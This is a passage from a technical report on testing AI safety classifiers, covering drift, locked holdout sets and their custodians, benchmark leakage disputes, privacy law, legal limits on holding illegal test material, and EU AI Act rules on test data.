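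The models' scores differ much more on the internal set than on the public ones. Safety Reasoner leads gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by about six points on the internal set, but the two are level on the 2022 set. One possible reason is that the public sets are too easy or have too many doubtful labels to show differences between good models. Another is that OpenAI developed Safety Reasoner for tasks resembling the internal test. Readers would need a description of the internal set to choose between these explanations.

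The report includes a test of how well the models answer exam questions in 14 languages. With the most reasoning effort, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 85.3% right in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. This suggests that it might also classify Yoruba text less reliably than Spanish text, though OpenAI notes that the test does not directly measure classification.

### Drift after release

The omni-moderation scores were 20 months old when OpenAI published them in June 2026. A released classifier stays the same while its inputs change, as users adopt new slang, chatbots gain new features and new jailbreaks spread. This change is called drift. Test data from a random split cannot reveal drift because they come from the same months as the training data.

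A time-based split imitates the passage of time. Developers train the classifier on prompts from before a certain date, choose its settings on prompts from the next month and test it on the month after that. Suppose a new jailbreak appears in that last month and accounts for 10% of harmful prompts. With a random split, the training data include examples of it, and the filter catches 95% of all harmful prompts. With a time-based split, the filter catches 95% of the familiar ones but only 30% of those using the new jailbreak. Its overall recall is

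0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%.

A time-based split gives a better forecast of how the filter will handle the next new jailbreak. By repeating the test with several dates, developers can estimate how fast recall declines and how often they need to retrain. All the prompts need to be labelled under one version of the harm policy, because a change of policy could otherwise look like drift. None of the developers' documents described here reports a time-based split. Google DeepMind's use of different products for training and testing is similar, but it does not measure change over time.

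After release, developers can easily monitor the share of inputs a classifier flags, but this reveals little about how many harmful inputs it misses. The hypothetical chatbot filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 2.09% of prompts when one in a thousand is harmful. If its recall halved, it would still flag 2.04%. A rise in the false positive rate from 2% to 2.05% would hide the change.

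Developers therefore need fresh labels. Labelling 500 flagged prompts is enough to estimate the filter's precision, which is 4.3%, to within about 2 percentage points. Harmful prompts that the filter misses are much harder to find. The filter passes 979,120 of every million prompts, and only 100 of those are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 passed prompts would contain about one harmful prompt.

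A more efficient method is to divide the passed prompts into bands by score and label more of those just below the threshold. Then

estimated misses = sum over bands of (prompts in the band × harmful share of the labelled sample).

If 80 of the 100 misses were among the 1% of passed prompts with the highest scores, labelling 5,000 prompts from that band would find about 41 of those misses. Developers still need a random sample from the lower bands, because a new type of attack may receive a score near zero.

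To collect training data, Markov and colleagues selected random production texts for labelling, along with ones the classifier scored highly and ones on which it was most uncertain. About 40% of the selected texts were harmful, compared with 3.4% of random ones. A test set built this way would overestimate recall unless its developers corrected for the selection, because most of its harmful texts would be ones the classifier had already scored as likely or possibly harmful.

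Labels take time, and researchers have proposed a method, the suitability filter, that gives a warning without them. It has three steps:

1. On labelled data, learn to predict from signals such as the classifier's confidence whether its answer is correct.
2. Apply this prediction to the labelled test set and to recent unlabelled inputs.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the predicted accuracy on recent inputs is lower by more than a margin set in advance.

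The method depends on confidence remaining a good guide to correctness, so it could miss errors like those of Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector, which was highly confident in most of its false alarms. It also monitors overall accuracy, which would fall by only 0.09 points if the chatbot filter stopped catching harmful prompts altogether. Applying the method to separate slices or to inputs with scores near the threshold would help only where the signals still reflect the errors.

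### What outsiders cannot check

The table compares what the developers have published.

| Classifier | Test data available to outsiders | Scores by slice | Error rates at a chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probes | None for the cyberattack tests | Nine slices | Yes |
| Anthropic's reused activations | OR-bench only | No | Recall across a range of false positive rates |
| OpenAI's 2022 classifier | Public sets only | By type of harm and public dataset | No |
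| Omni-moderation | Public sets only | By type of harm | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Public sets only | No | No, only F1 and accuracy |

Google DeepMind published the most detail, so outsiders can find the most faults in its study. Readers can discover the discrepancy in the weights only because the study lists the error rate for every slice, and the study also describes the choices that involved test data. OpenAI's two recent documents describe no such choices, so readers cannot tell whether there were none or OpenAI left them out.

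Outsiders can test some of these classifiers themselves. Anyone can send labelled prompts to omni-moderation, which is free up to a certain rate, or download gpt-oss-safeguard and measure its errors in Yoruba. But outsiders have neither Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes nor the prompts used to test them. They also cannot check the labels, which matters because the researchers suspect that labelling mistakes explain some of the poor results.

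Outsiders also cannot confirm that any of the developers' own test data stayed locked, because none of these documents includes a complete log of how the data was used.

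## Who may see, query and replace a locked holdout

To keep a complete log of how its test data are used, a company needs rules about who may use them and for what. The most important rule is that a custodian, a person or team that takes no part in developing the classifier, stores the holdout and runs the tests.

### From sampling to retirement

The table applies this rule to a company that builds the chatbot filter.

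| Step | Decision | Who should make it | Record that would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which prompts enter the holdout | Custodian, before developers receive any data | Sampling code and random seed, which reproduce the selection |
| Labelling | Which prompts count as harmful | Policy team and labellers who have not seen the filter's scores | Each labeller's original judgements, with dates |
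| Sealing | Who can open the file | Custodian | Checksum of the file and a log of everyone who opened it |
| First scoring | When the filter is finished | Developers, who then hand it over | Hash of the filter and its threshold, dated before the test |
| Further queries | Whether to allow another test | Someone responsible for neither the filter nor its release date | Log of every score, including unpublished ones |
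| Retirement | When to stop using the holdout | Custodian and policy team, under conditions set in advance | Date and reason, kept with the latest scores |

These records expose a breach only if someone compares them. If the filter in use has a different hash from the one in the test record, the company changed the filter after the test. If the test server recorded nine runs and the log lists two scores, seven scores are missing. A checksum, like those for PIDS-Bench, would show that a label had changed but not that a developer had read the file. A log of who opened the file can't show who opened a second copy on a developer's laptop, so the custodian should remove the holdout from the data before the developers receive the rest.

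A small company may not have enough staff to keep these roles apart. It could hire an outside firm as custodian, preferably one that doesn't also sell it training data, because the same people might then write both the training and test prompts.

### Four existing arrangements

DataRobot's *Unlock Holdout* documents a lock built into commercial software for training models. The safety benchmark AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons, and the mathematics problem set FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, test language models, not classifiers. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has issued guidance on computer-assisted detection software, a kind of classifier that marks possible abnormalities in medical images.

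| Arrangement | What it protects | From whom | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataRobot | Scores on the holdout | The developers, until they unlock them | Only what the developers choose to show |
| AILuminate | Official prompts and the model that grades responses | Developers of the tested models | The published method, the grades and a sample of practice prompts |
| FrontierMath | Solutions to 50 problems | OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark | A few public problems and Epoch AI's account of the contract |
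| FDA guidance | Test images and results for individual cases | Everyone outside the assessment team | The FDA can review the manufacturer's records |

DataRobot sets aside 20% of the user's data as a holdout by default. The company advises users to unlock it only after making every decision about their models. Unlocking is permanent and reveals the scores of all models in the project at once, so a team with 100 candidates can then pick the highest, which brings back the bias from choosing the luckiest candidate. One user in the forum thread *When do we unlock holdout data?* describes getting holdout scores for new models as well. According to DataRobot's *Data partitioning and validation*, only the older "Classic" version hides the score behind a padlock. The lock can help a careful team avoid looking too early, but it is weak evidence to anyone else that the team didn't look early, since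 the team supplied the data and could have kept a copy.

AILuminate has stronger protection because developers never receive the official prompts as a file. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each, drawn at random from one pool and covering 12 categories of harm. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons gives developers notice and a practice test before it includes their models in the benchmark. After the official test, developers receive a grade report but cannot see which prompts their model failed, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*.

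The random draw makes it possible to check for overfitting to the practice prompts. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of practice prompts and 3% of official ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error for the difference is about 0.4 percentage points. (The true margin would be somewhat wider, since some prompts are variants of others.) The check would not detect overfitting if a developer had trained on both sets. For that case, MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

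MLCommons also keeps the details of its evaluator secret. The evaluator is a group of language models that label each response as acceptable or not, so it is a safety classifier too. A developer with a copy could use it to block every response that the benchmark would count as harmful, and so get a perfect score even if its chatbot was not completely safe. The benchmark tests safety classifiers only as part of a chatbot.

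MLCommons forbids developers from advertising a grade for a chatbot whose weights, instructions or safety features differ from those tested. It relies on technical measures and periodic declarations from developers to check compliance, and a violation can lead to a permanent ban. Members of the public can see the grades but have no way to confirm the declarations.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that the contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role without permission, which OpenAI gave shortly before announcing its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with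 o3* reports that most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was still finishing the holdout when it published this explanation, so no one could have used it to independently check the o3 results announced earlier.

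OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. A participant in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* objected that the company could still use them for validation, for example to choose between models that judge steps of reasoning. The objection is sound, because a promise not to train on the problems prevents contamination but not adaptive reuse. It is not evidence that OpenAI used them this way. OpenAI staff denied that the problems had guided the development of o3, but outsiders had no query log to check the denial against.

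The custodian of a safety classifier's holdout has to hide the prompts as well as the labels. Withholding only the labels would give almost no protection, because anyone who can read a test prompt can usually guess whether its label is "harmful". In mathematics, withholding only the solutions gives some protection, since many of the test problems take specialists hours or days to solve.

### The FDA's conditions for reuse

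The FDA discourages repeated use of test data but recognises that medical images are hard to obtain. It recommends that a manufacturer who wants to reuse them should:

- select the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time;
- retire images from outdated equipment or procedures;
- set a small, fixed limit on how often it uses each case;
- keep the images and the results for individual cases within the assessment team, so that developers receive only summary results;
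- log each use of the data, with the person, the test conditions and the summary results.

The audit trail should also show that the manufacturer froze the algorithm before the test, and it should list every other algorithm tested on the same data, including any whose results the manufacturer never reported to the FDA. This would expose a company that tested ten versions and submitted only the best. The FDA also rules out filling a test set with cases chosen by how the device performed on them, although it accepts extra cases that doctors find difficult.

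The guidance is not binding, and an omitted log entry may go undetected because the manufacturer keeps the log itself. The guidance is still the most complete of the four models for a safety classifier. A company could adopt all five conditions with its own staff, and an outside auditor could compare the log with the server's records.

### Wrong labels that nobody outside can see

Hiding a test set makes it hard to train on, but it also prevents developers and outsiders from finding wrong labels. If 30 of the 1,000 prompts labelled harmful in a holdout are actually harmless, a perfect filter would appear to miss 3% of harmful prompts. Very low false positive rates are even more sensitive to wrong labels. If 20 of 10,000 prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect filter would appear to have a false positive rate of 0.2%, twice a target of 0.1%.

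AILuminate has a similar problem with its evaluator. The top grade, "Excellent", allows harmful answers to at most 0.1% of prompts, or 12 of 12,000. If the evaluator wrongly marked 0.5% of acceptable responses as harmful, a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to give about 60 harmful answers and would miss the grade. Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and they designed the evaluator to err towards marking responses as harmful. The lower grades compare each chatbot with a reference system scored by the same evaluator, which cancels out much of the bias, but the top grade has no such comparison. Developers can see how the evaluator classified their practice responses, so they can find common types of mistakes without seeing the official prompts.

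The custodian of a hidden set of labelled prompts can commission a review of the labels and issue a corrected version with its own number and checksum. Every earlier filter then needs a new score on the corrected version, because otherwise a change of labels could look like progress. The review takes expert time, and rescoring requires the company to keep its old filters in working order. The reviewers have to stay out of development because they have read the prompts.

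Reviewers should check a random sample of the prompts that the filter appeared to get right as well as those it appeared to get wrong, because checking only the apparent errors can make the measured accuracy less reliable. Suppose a filter is right on 1,900 of 2,000 prompts, or 95%, and 60 prompts have wrong labels. The filter makes the same mistake as the labellers on 40 of those 60, perhaps because it learned from the same people's judgements. Its measured accuracy is then 96%. A review of its 80 apparent errors corrects 20 labels and raises the score to 97%, which is further from the true 95%. The other 40 wrong labels are among the 1,920 prompts that the filter appeared to get right, and a random check of 400 of those would find about eight.

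### Comparing filters as the test set ages

A company can use a frozen test set to compare this year's filter with last year's, but its scores reflect performance on current prompts less accurately each year as prompts and policies change.

One answer is to add new prompts in each version of the test. MLCommons notes changes to the AILuminate prompts in each release and requires anyone who publishes a result from a retired version to declare it obsolete. AILuminate grades are also hard to compare over time, because all but the top grade depend on a reference system that Ghosh and colleagues expect to improve.

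To compare filters across versions, a company has to run an old filter on the new prompts. Suppose last year's filter had a recall of 92% on last year's test set, and the new filter has 90% on this year's. If the old filter catches only 86% of this year's harmful prompts, the new one is four points better despite its lower score, and the test has become harder. If the policy has changed, the custodian has to relabel the old prompts first.

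When a test combines previously used cases with unused ones, the FDA recommends reporting results for each group separately. For example, a filter might catch 95% of 600 reused harmful prompts but only 90% of 400 fresh ones. The margin of error for this five-point difference is about 3.4 points, so chance is an unlikely cause. Either tuning to the reused prompts or a change in users' behaviour could explain it. As in a matched replication, the company can distinguish these explanations by testing both groups on a filter that it finished before anyone used either group.

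Prompts held in reserve still go out of date. A custodian who collects 6,000 prompts today, seals them in three sets of 2,000 and uses one set each year will open the last set when it is two years old. No one will have tuned a classifier against that set, but it will not contain any slang or jailbreaks that appeared after the prompts were collected. Collecting new prompts every year avoids this, but it means repeating the sampling and labelling, within the legal limits on keeping such material.

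### Repairing a failure found by the test

If the locked test shows that the chatbot filter misses 60% of harmful prompts in Spanish, the company has to fix the filter. The most direct method is to give the missed prompts to the developers as training data. Those prompts can no longer be used to test the repaired filter, and removing them from the holdout makes results on the rest misleading. If a filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the custodian removes those 100, even the unrepaired filter has a recall of 100% on the remaining 900.

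The custodian could instead reveal only that recall is poor in Spanish. The prompts would stay hidden, but the repaired filter's score on them would be a validation score.

Collecting a new sample after each repair avoids this but can be expensive. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, labellers would have to read about a million randomly selected prompts to find 1,000 harmful ones. A cheaper option is to collect a few hundred new Spanish prompts to test the repair, and to use the old holdout once more to check whether the repair damaged performance elsewhere. The custodian should log that reuse as another query and widen the margin of error to account for it.

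Not every change requires new test data. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers studies of doctors using the software, encourages new cases after retraining. If a manufacturer changes only how the software draws attention to an abnormality, it may be able to reuse the cases with a new group of doctors. By the same logic, a company that rewrites its filter's refusal message can keep its test prompts, but one that moves the threshold in response to a locked score needs new ones.

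The company should repair a serious failure without waiting for the custodian to collect a new sample. It can release the repaired filter based on validation data, state that the filter has no score on the locked holdout yet, and test it when the new prompts are ready.

### Keeping test prompts out of training data

One common control is a canary string, a long random code that the makers of a test set put in every copy of the file. Developers who gather text from the web can search for the code and delete any document that contains it. If a language model can complete the code from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly included a document with that code. The code gives no protection if someone posts the prompts without it or if developers do not search for it.

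Many safety classifiers return only a score, so they cannot output a code they have memorised. A custodian could instead add 50 meaningless prompts, label them by coin toss, and leave them out of the official score. A classifier that had never seen those labels would match about 25 of them, whatever rule it followed, and would match 35 or more only about 0.3% of the time. Matching 35 or more would therefore suggest that the labelled file had leaked into the classifier's training data. This test would not detect a leak of the prompts without their labels.

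Restricting who receives the prompts prevents leaks more directly, but the system being tested has to receive them. When MLCommons tests a company's chatbot online, the official prompts reach a server that the company may control. MLCommons asks companies not to record, share or train on the prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluations have long depended on contracts and on promises not to log the prompts.

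They describe a pilot at Google DeepMind that replaced some of this trust with a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's operator. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises one of the tests, which gave unused AILuminate prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

1. Google and the evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), approved the code that would run in the enclave.
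2. The hardware provided evidence that the enclave was running that code.
3. The encrypted model and the encrypted prompts entered the enclave.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results.

Google could not see the prompts, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. In the second step, a secure chip provides the evidence by signing a record of the software with a key designed to stay inside the chip. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for using this technique in safety tests, cites known attacks on such hardware, so the parties still have to trust the chip's maker and keep its software up to date. The enclave also can't show whether the labels are right or whether a prompt leaked before the test. The pilot tested a language model in Google's own cloud, but the same procedure should work for a safety classifier, which is often smaller and cheaper to run.

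A public body can also act as custodian. NIST, the US standards institute, has started a programme that tests volunteers' models on data the volunteers cannot see. The evaluation period began in August 2026. The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none tests safety classifiers.

Overlap checks search the training data for test prompts. The developers and the custodian may each want to keep their text private, so the developers can send the custodian hashes of short word sequences from the training data. Matching hashes reveal near copies as well as exact ones. For example, a 40-word prompt contains 33 eight-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle leaves 25 of them intact. A full paraphrase may share no sequences with the original, so the custodian usually has to see the training text to find it.

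The custodian should repeat the check whenever the developers add training data, and report only whether the overlap is above an agreed limit, because a list of matching prompts would reveal what is in the holdout. The check cannot cover data that the developers do not have. Many safety classifiers start from a language model that another company trained on undisclosed text. For those, the custodian can rule out earlier exposure only by using prompts written after that model's training ended.

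## Privacy, illegal material and group labels in test data

A custodian can protect a holdout set only if the company may lawfully keep the data in it. The law restricts some of the most realistic and informative test data: conversations with real users, material that is illegal or dangerous to hold, and records of people's ethnicity, religion or health.

### User conversations under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. A chatbot prompt can identify its writer without naming them, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses. Prompts about self-harm usually reveal something about the writer's health, and the GDPR protects health data more strictly as a "special category", so the best prompts for testing a self-harm classifier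 are among the hardest to keep.

Under purpose limitation, a company may use personal data only for the purposes it stated when it collected them, or for compatible ones. If someone asks a chatbot about a rash, using that message to test a safety filter is a different purpose from answering it. The company can name such testing in its privacy notice from the start. Otherwise it has to assess whether the new use is compatible, considering how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and what safeguards it has.

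The GDPR treats reusing personal data for scientific research as compatible with the purpose it was collected for, if safeguards are in place. Whether a company's test of its own filter counts as scientific research is debatable. The GDPR's recitals (its explanatory introduction) mention privately funded research and technological development as examples. European data protection authorities have read "scientific research" more narrowly, as a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field.

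Under the GDPR, a company may keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so the company has to choose one and justify it. Comparing filters from year to year might justify keeping a holdout for a few years, but a vague hope that the prompts will be useful later would not.

These rules may change. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still under negotiation in April 2026, when delegations received the Council of the European Union's *Presidency revised compromise text of the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

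### Deleting one person from a frozen set

People can ask a company to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. There is an exception for research and statistics if erasure would seriously impair the work, but removing three prompts from a holdout of 2,000 would hardly do that. It would change the file's checksum, however, just as tampering would. The custodian can keep the record intact as follows:

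1. Delete the three prompts, their labels and every filter's stored decisions on them.
2. Give the remaining 1,997 prompts a new version number and checksum.
3. Log the date, the number of prompts and the reason, without the text or the person's name.
4. Recalculate earlier filters' scores from their stored decisions on the remaining prompts.

No filter has to run again, and three deletions can change accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points. Many deletions on one topic would matter more. If the filter catches 80% of self-harm prompts, deleting 20 of the 50 in the test set increases the margin of error for its recall on them from about 11 percentage points to 14. The remaining prompts may also be unrepresentative, since people who wrote about the most painful subjects may be more likely to ask for deletion.

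Keeping a separate hash of each prompt can undermine the deletion of the prompt itself. Anyone who suspects the wording of a short prompt can hash their guess and look for a match, so the hash may still be personal data. Using one checksum for the whole file largely avoids this.

The company also has to find the person's prompts. A table that links prompts to accounts makes this easy, but it keeps every prompt tied to a person. Destroying the table protects privacy better, and the GDPR does not require companies to keep identifying data just to answer such requests. But a prompt with recognisable details remains personal data, and its writer can still ask the company to delete it by supplying the wording.

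### Removing personal details

Software can replace names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. Fully anonymous text falls outside the GDPR, but replacing these details often doesn't make text anonymous. A prompt from "the only midwife on the island" identifies its writer without a name. The software also misses some details. If it finds 98% of the 30,000 names and addresses in a set of 10,000 conversations, 600 remain.

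Replacing names with placeholders can also change a test's result. A name may show whether a message threatens a neighbour or a film character. Names can suggest ethnicity or religion, so removing them can hide the bias that a slice was meant to reveal. If the filter was not trained on text with placeholders, they make the text out-of-distribution.

A company can measure this loss by scoring the filter on both versions before it deletes the originals. If the filter catches 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts in their original wording and 880 with placeholders, removing the details has lowered measured recall by two percentage points. Invented names of the same kind usually keep the text closer to what users write than placeholders do.

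### Evaluation without reading the data

Some contracts are stricter than the GDPR and forbid the provider from storing prompts or letting its staff read them. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested whether a second model could judge a safety classifier's decisions on text that no person may read.

Researchers ran three safety classifiers on 13 public datasets and recorded whether each decision was correct. A "correctness model" then received a text and the classifier's decision, and predicted whether the decision was right. They tested this model by leaving out one dataset at a time.

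They also tested a stricter arrangement in which not even a model may read the text. Software first removes personal details. An embedding model turns the text into 3,072 numbers, and a further step keeps only each number's sign and adds random noise. A small neural network then judges the classifier's decision from this "fingerprint".

The table shows how often each method was right about the classifiers' decisions, averaged over the left-out datasets. The GPT-5.4 column gives the best result from three ways of prompting that model.

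| Safety classifier | Trusting every decision | GPT-5.4 reads the text | Network with full embeddings | Network with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1-2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 79% | 71% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 70% | 72% |

The first column equals the classifier's own accuracy. Fingerprints improved on that baseline by at most three points, and accuracy fell slightly for Qwen3Guard. The fingerprint network recognised only 14% to 29% of the classifiers' errors, compared with 61% to 72% for GPT-5.4. The study doesn't show how much of the loss came from removing personal details and how much from the later steps.

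GPT-5.4 produced better results because it is a stronger classifier. Judging whether a yes-or-no decision is right also determines the correct label, so the method amounts to a second classification by a stronger model. It fails when both models make the same mistake. The version with the best average for Qwen3Guard improved on the baseline for only six of the 13 datasets.

When errors are rare, even a good correctness model is a poor substitute for labels. The hypothetical chatbot filter is wrong about roughly 20,000 of a million live prompts. If a correctness model wrongly flagged 5% of the filter's correct decisions, it would raise about 49,000 false alarms. Some of the tested models also gave a probability that each decision was correct, but even the best of these were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to choose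 which decisions need further checking, and advise against using it to estimate a classifier's accuracy.

If a contract requires the provider to delete prompts immediately, the provider has no frozen set for testing next year's filter. It can compare two filters only by running both on the same live prompts.

### Material that is illegal to hold

Child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess in many countries, so a company generally cannot collect it to test a detector. UK law also covers AI-generated images, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A company therefore cannot avoid the law by making artificial examples. British law allows a defence of "legitimate reason" for possession, but the holder has to prove it in court. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government accepts that companies are legally blocked from testing whether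 their AI models can produce such material, or face significant legal risk if they try.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to change this. It lets a minister issue regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for listed offences. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow the minister to suspend or withdraw it, impose fees and make breaches punishable with a fine. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government widened an earlier version of the power to cover advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images shared or created without consent.

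The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it gives no protection until the regulations exist, and the government does not appear to have made any by early October 2026.

The section also seems not to cover some tests of safety classifiers. It covers testing to investigate whether technology was made or adapted to create illegal material, or whether it could be used to do so. A company that tests an image generator with its safety filter on seems to qualify. Measuring the recall of a separate detector on a stored collection of illegal images serves neither purpose, because a detector doesn't create images.

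Supporters of the change disagree about whether testing should be mandatory. The Act only permits it, but the children's charity NSPCC wants it to be required, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the government has also promised strict operational safeguards.

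EU law will soon make evidence about these filters more important. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a general-purpose generator can fall under the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include prompt guardrails and content classification, and they must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, but the recitals give no acceptable error rate.

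The recitals also allow red-teaming and evaluation with child sexual abuse material, but only where national law provides a defence. In other countries, developers may have to show that a filter works even though they cannot legally hold the material needed to test it directly.

### Substitutes for illegal images

| Substitute | What it can measure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of known files | Whether matching software finds copies | How a classifier handles new images |
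| Lawful images with some of the same features | Whether the classifier recognises each feature | Whether it recognises them in real abuse material |
| A test run by a body that may hold the material | Recall on real material | Why the classifier missed a particular image |

British police have a database of millions of known child sexual abuse files, and border officers can scan a device for them in about 15 seconds. The UK government acknowledges that the scan cannot find material that is not yet in the database. Finding that material requires a classifier, which can't be tested with a list of hashes because it needs the images themselves. The amount of new material is also growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, based on the published growth rate.

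A detector of child sexual abuse images can be partly tested on lawful images. Suppose it flags an image only if it recognises both sexual content and a child. It recognises sexual content in 95% of lawful sexual images of adults, and a child in 90% of ordinary family photos of children. If both rates held for abuse images, the detector would catch between 85% and 90% of them, depending on how much the two kinds of error overlapped. But the rates may not hold, because abuse images can differ from family photos in lighting, framing and quality.

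The most direct method is to send the classifier to an organisation that is legally allowed to hold the material, which runs the test on its own computers and returns only the number of misses and false alarms, if possible by type of image. The British plans would let technology companies and child safety charities act as authorised testers, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. For detectors, the choice of organisation would still depend on other legal permissions, given the wording of section 111.

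### Questions about weapons

A request for help with a weapon is usually lawful to store, but a detailed request can contain dangerous information, and a chatbot's answer can contain more. In the UK, holding information useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse can be an offence. The Terrorism Act 2000 lists academic research and journalism as examples of reasonable excuses. Testing a safety filter isn't listed, but it might also qualify.

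Developers can have experts or language models write test questions that resemble dangerous ones but omit critical details. These questions test whether a classifier recognises the topic, but they may not test whether it can tell a textbook question from a dangerous one, where misses and false alarms are both likely. Synthetic text can also be a poor imitation of real traffic, as OpenAI found in 2022 when it trained classifiers to detect self-harm.

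Testing a classifier that checks a chatbot's answers requires examples of harmful answers. A company could have a chatbot generate these on an isolated computer, score the classifier there and then delete them. This leaves no harmful answers to steal, but a later classifier would be tested on different ones. The company could reuse the same questions, but it would have to treat differences between the two sets of answers as a further source of error when comparing the classifiers.

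### When a slice needs sensitive data

A slice can be defined by the group a text mentions or by the group its writer belongs to. HateCheck and CivilComments have slices of the first kind. An annotator can usually label a comment as being about Muslims without information about any identifiable person's religion. But a company that wants to know whether its filter blocks Muslim users more often than others has to know or infer which users are Muslim.

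Inferring group labels doesn't avoid the GDPR's restrictions, because a guess about someone's religion from their name or writing is also sensitive data. A company could instead pay volunteers, with their explicit consent, to state their group and write harmless prompts for the test. These prompts would be easier to keep, but people may write differently when they know they're writing for a test.

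### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its own rules for test data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes these definitions:

- Training data serve to fit a system's learnable parameters.
- Validation data serve to evaluate the trained system and to tune its other parameters and its learning process.
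- Testing data serve for an "independent evaluation" that confirms the expected performance before release.

A threshold is one of the "other parameters", so data used to choose it are also validation data under the Act. The Act's definition of testing data is similar to that of a locked holdout but weaker, because it does not define "independent" or limit how often developers may score candidates on the same data.

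Article 10 applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. The provider's training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also document where the data came from, including why any personal data were originally collected, and check the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights.

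The duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Does a safety classifier fall under Article 10?

An ordinary chatbot filter probably doesn't count as high-risk under the amended EU AI Act. The Act's definition of a "safety component" includes a part of a product or AI system whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, so a classifier that blocks instructions for weapons could qualify. But under the Act's product rules, a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs an outside conformity assessment.

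The same classifier could therefore have a different status in another product. If a chatbot for patients is regulated as a medical device and needs such an assessment, a filter that stops it from giving dangerous advice could count as a high-risk safety component. A classifier could also be high-risk because of its use. An employer that scans staff messages to evaluate employees' behaviour would probably be using a high-risk system, since Annex III covers monitoring workers. Annex III does not list scanning customers' prompts for harmful requests.

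Research and testing before release are outside the Act's scope, except for tests in real-world conditions, but data protection law still applies to them.

### Permission to test for bias

The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The provider of an ordinary chatbot filter thus gains the permission without taking on Article 10's duties. According to the European Union, the previous limits and safeguards still apply:

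- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The company restricts and documents access, limits reuse and protects the data with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes).
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
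- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

These conditions conflict with good practice for a locked holdout. The third may rule out an outside custodian. The fourth could require a company to delete the group labels soon after a repaired filter passes its test, although it would need them to check whether the bias returned in the next version. The company could keep the old results for each group and, if it had another legal basis, the prompts without their group labels. To test for the same bias again, it would have to justify either collecting group labels again or, from the start, keeping them for longer.

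The European Union justifies the extension by pointing out that systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate, for example when authorities use them to assess permit applications. The EU's data protection authorities did not oppose testing for bias but wanted the processing to remain strictly necessary and its scope clearly limited, the National Law Review reports. The final text requires strict necessity but covers a very wide range of systems.

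### The people who label

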